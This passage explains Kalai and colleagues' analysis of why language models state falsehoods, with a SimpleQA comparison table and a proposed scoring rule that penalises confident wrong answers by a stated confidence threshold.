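Kalai and colleagues generalize this by linking the task of producing true statements to the task of judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the second task, apart from some correction terms. They also derive an estimate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained just to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

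These results concern the first stage of training. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and a system that declined every question it couldn't look up would never invent a birthday. According to Kalai and colleagues, this hasn't happened more because of the way developers grade models. Nearly all the popular tests they examined give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting doubt earns none.

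OpenAI, where several of the authors work, published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below show how the ranking depends on the cost of an error:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
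| Points per 100 questions, errors cost one point | −4 | −51 |

Under the usual grading, the model that was wrong three times out of four comes first.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Someone who is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p exceeds t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and guessing with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. They want the main tests to adopt this, because a separate test for false statements would have little influence while every other test rewarded guessing.

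Someone has to choose the threshold t, because it isn't in the text the model learned from. A person looking for café names might set it at 0, since a bad suggestion does no harm. A pharmacist checking a dose might set it at 0.99, which deducts 99 points for each error. Both could use the same model with the same calibrated probabilities.
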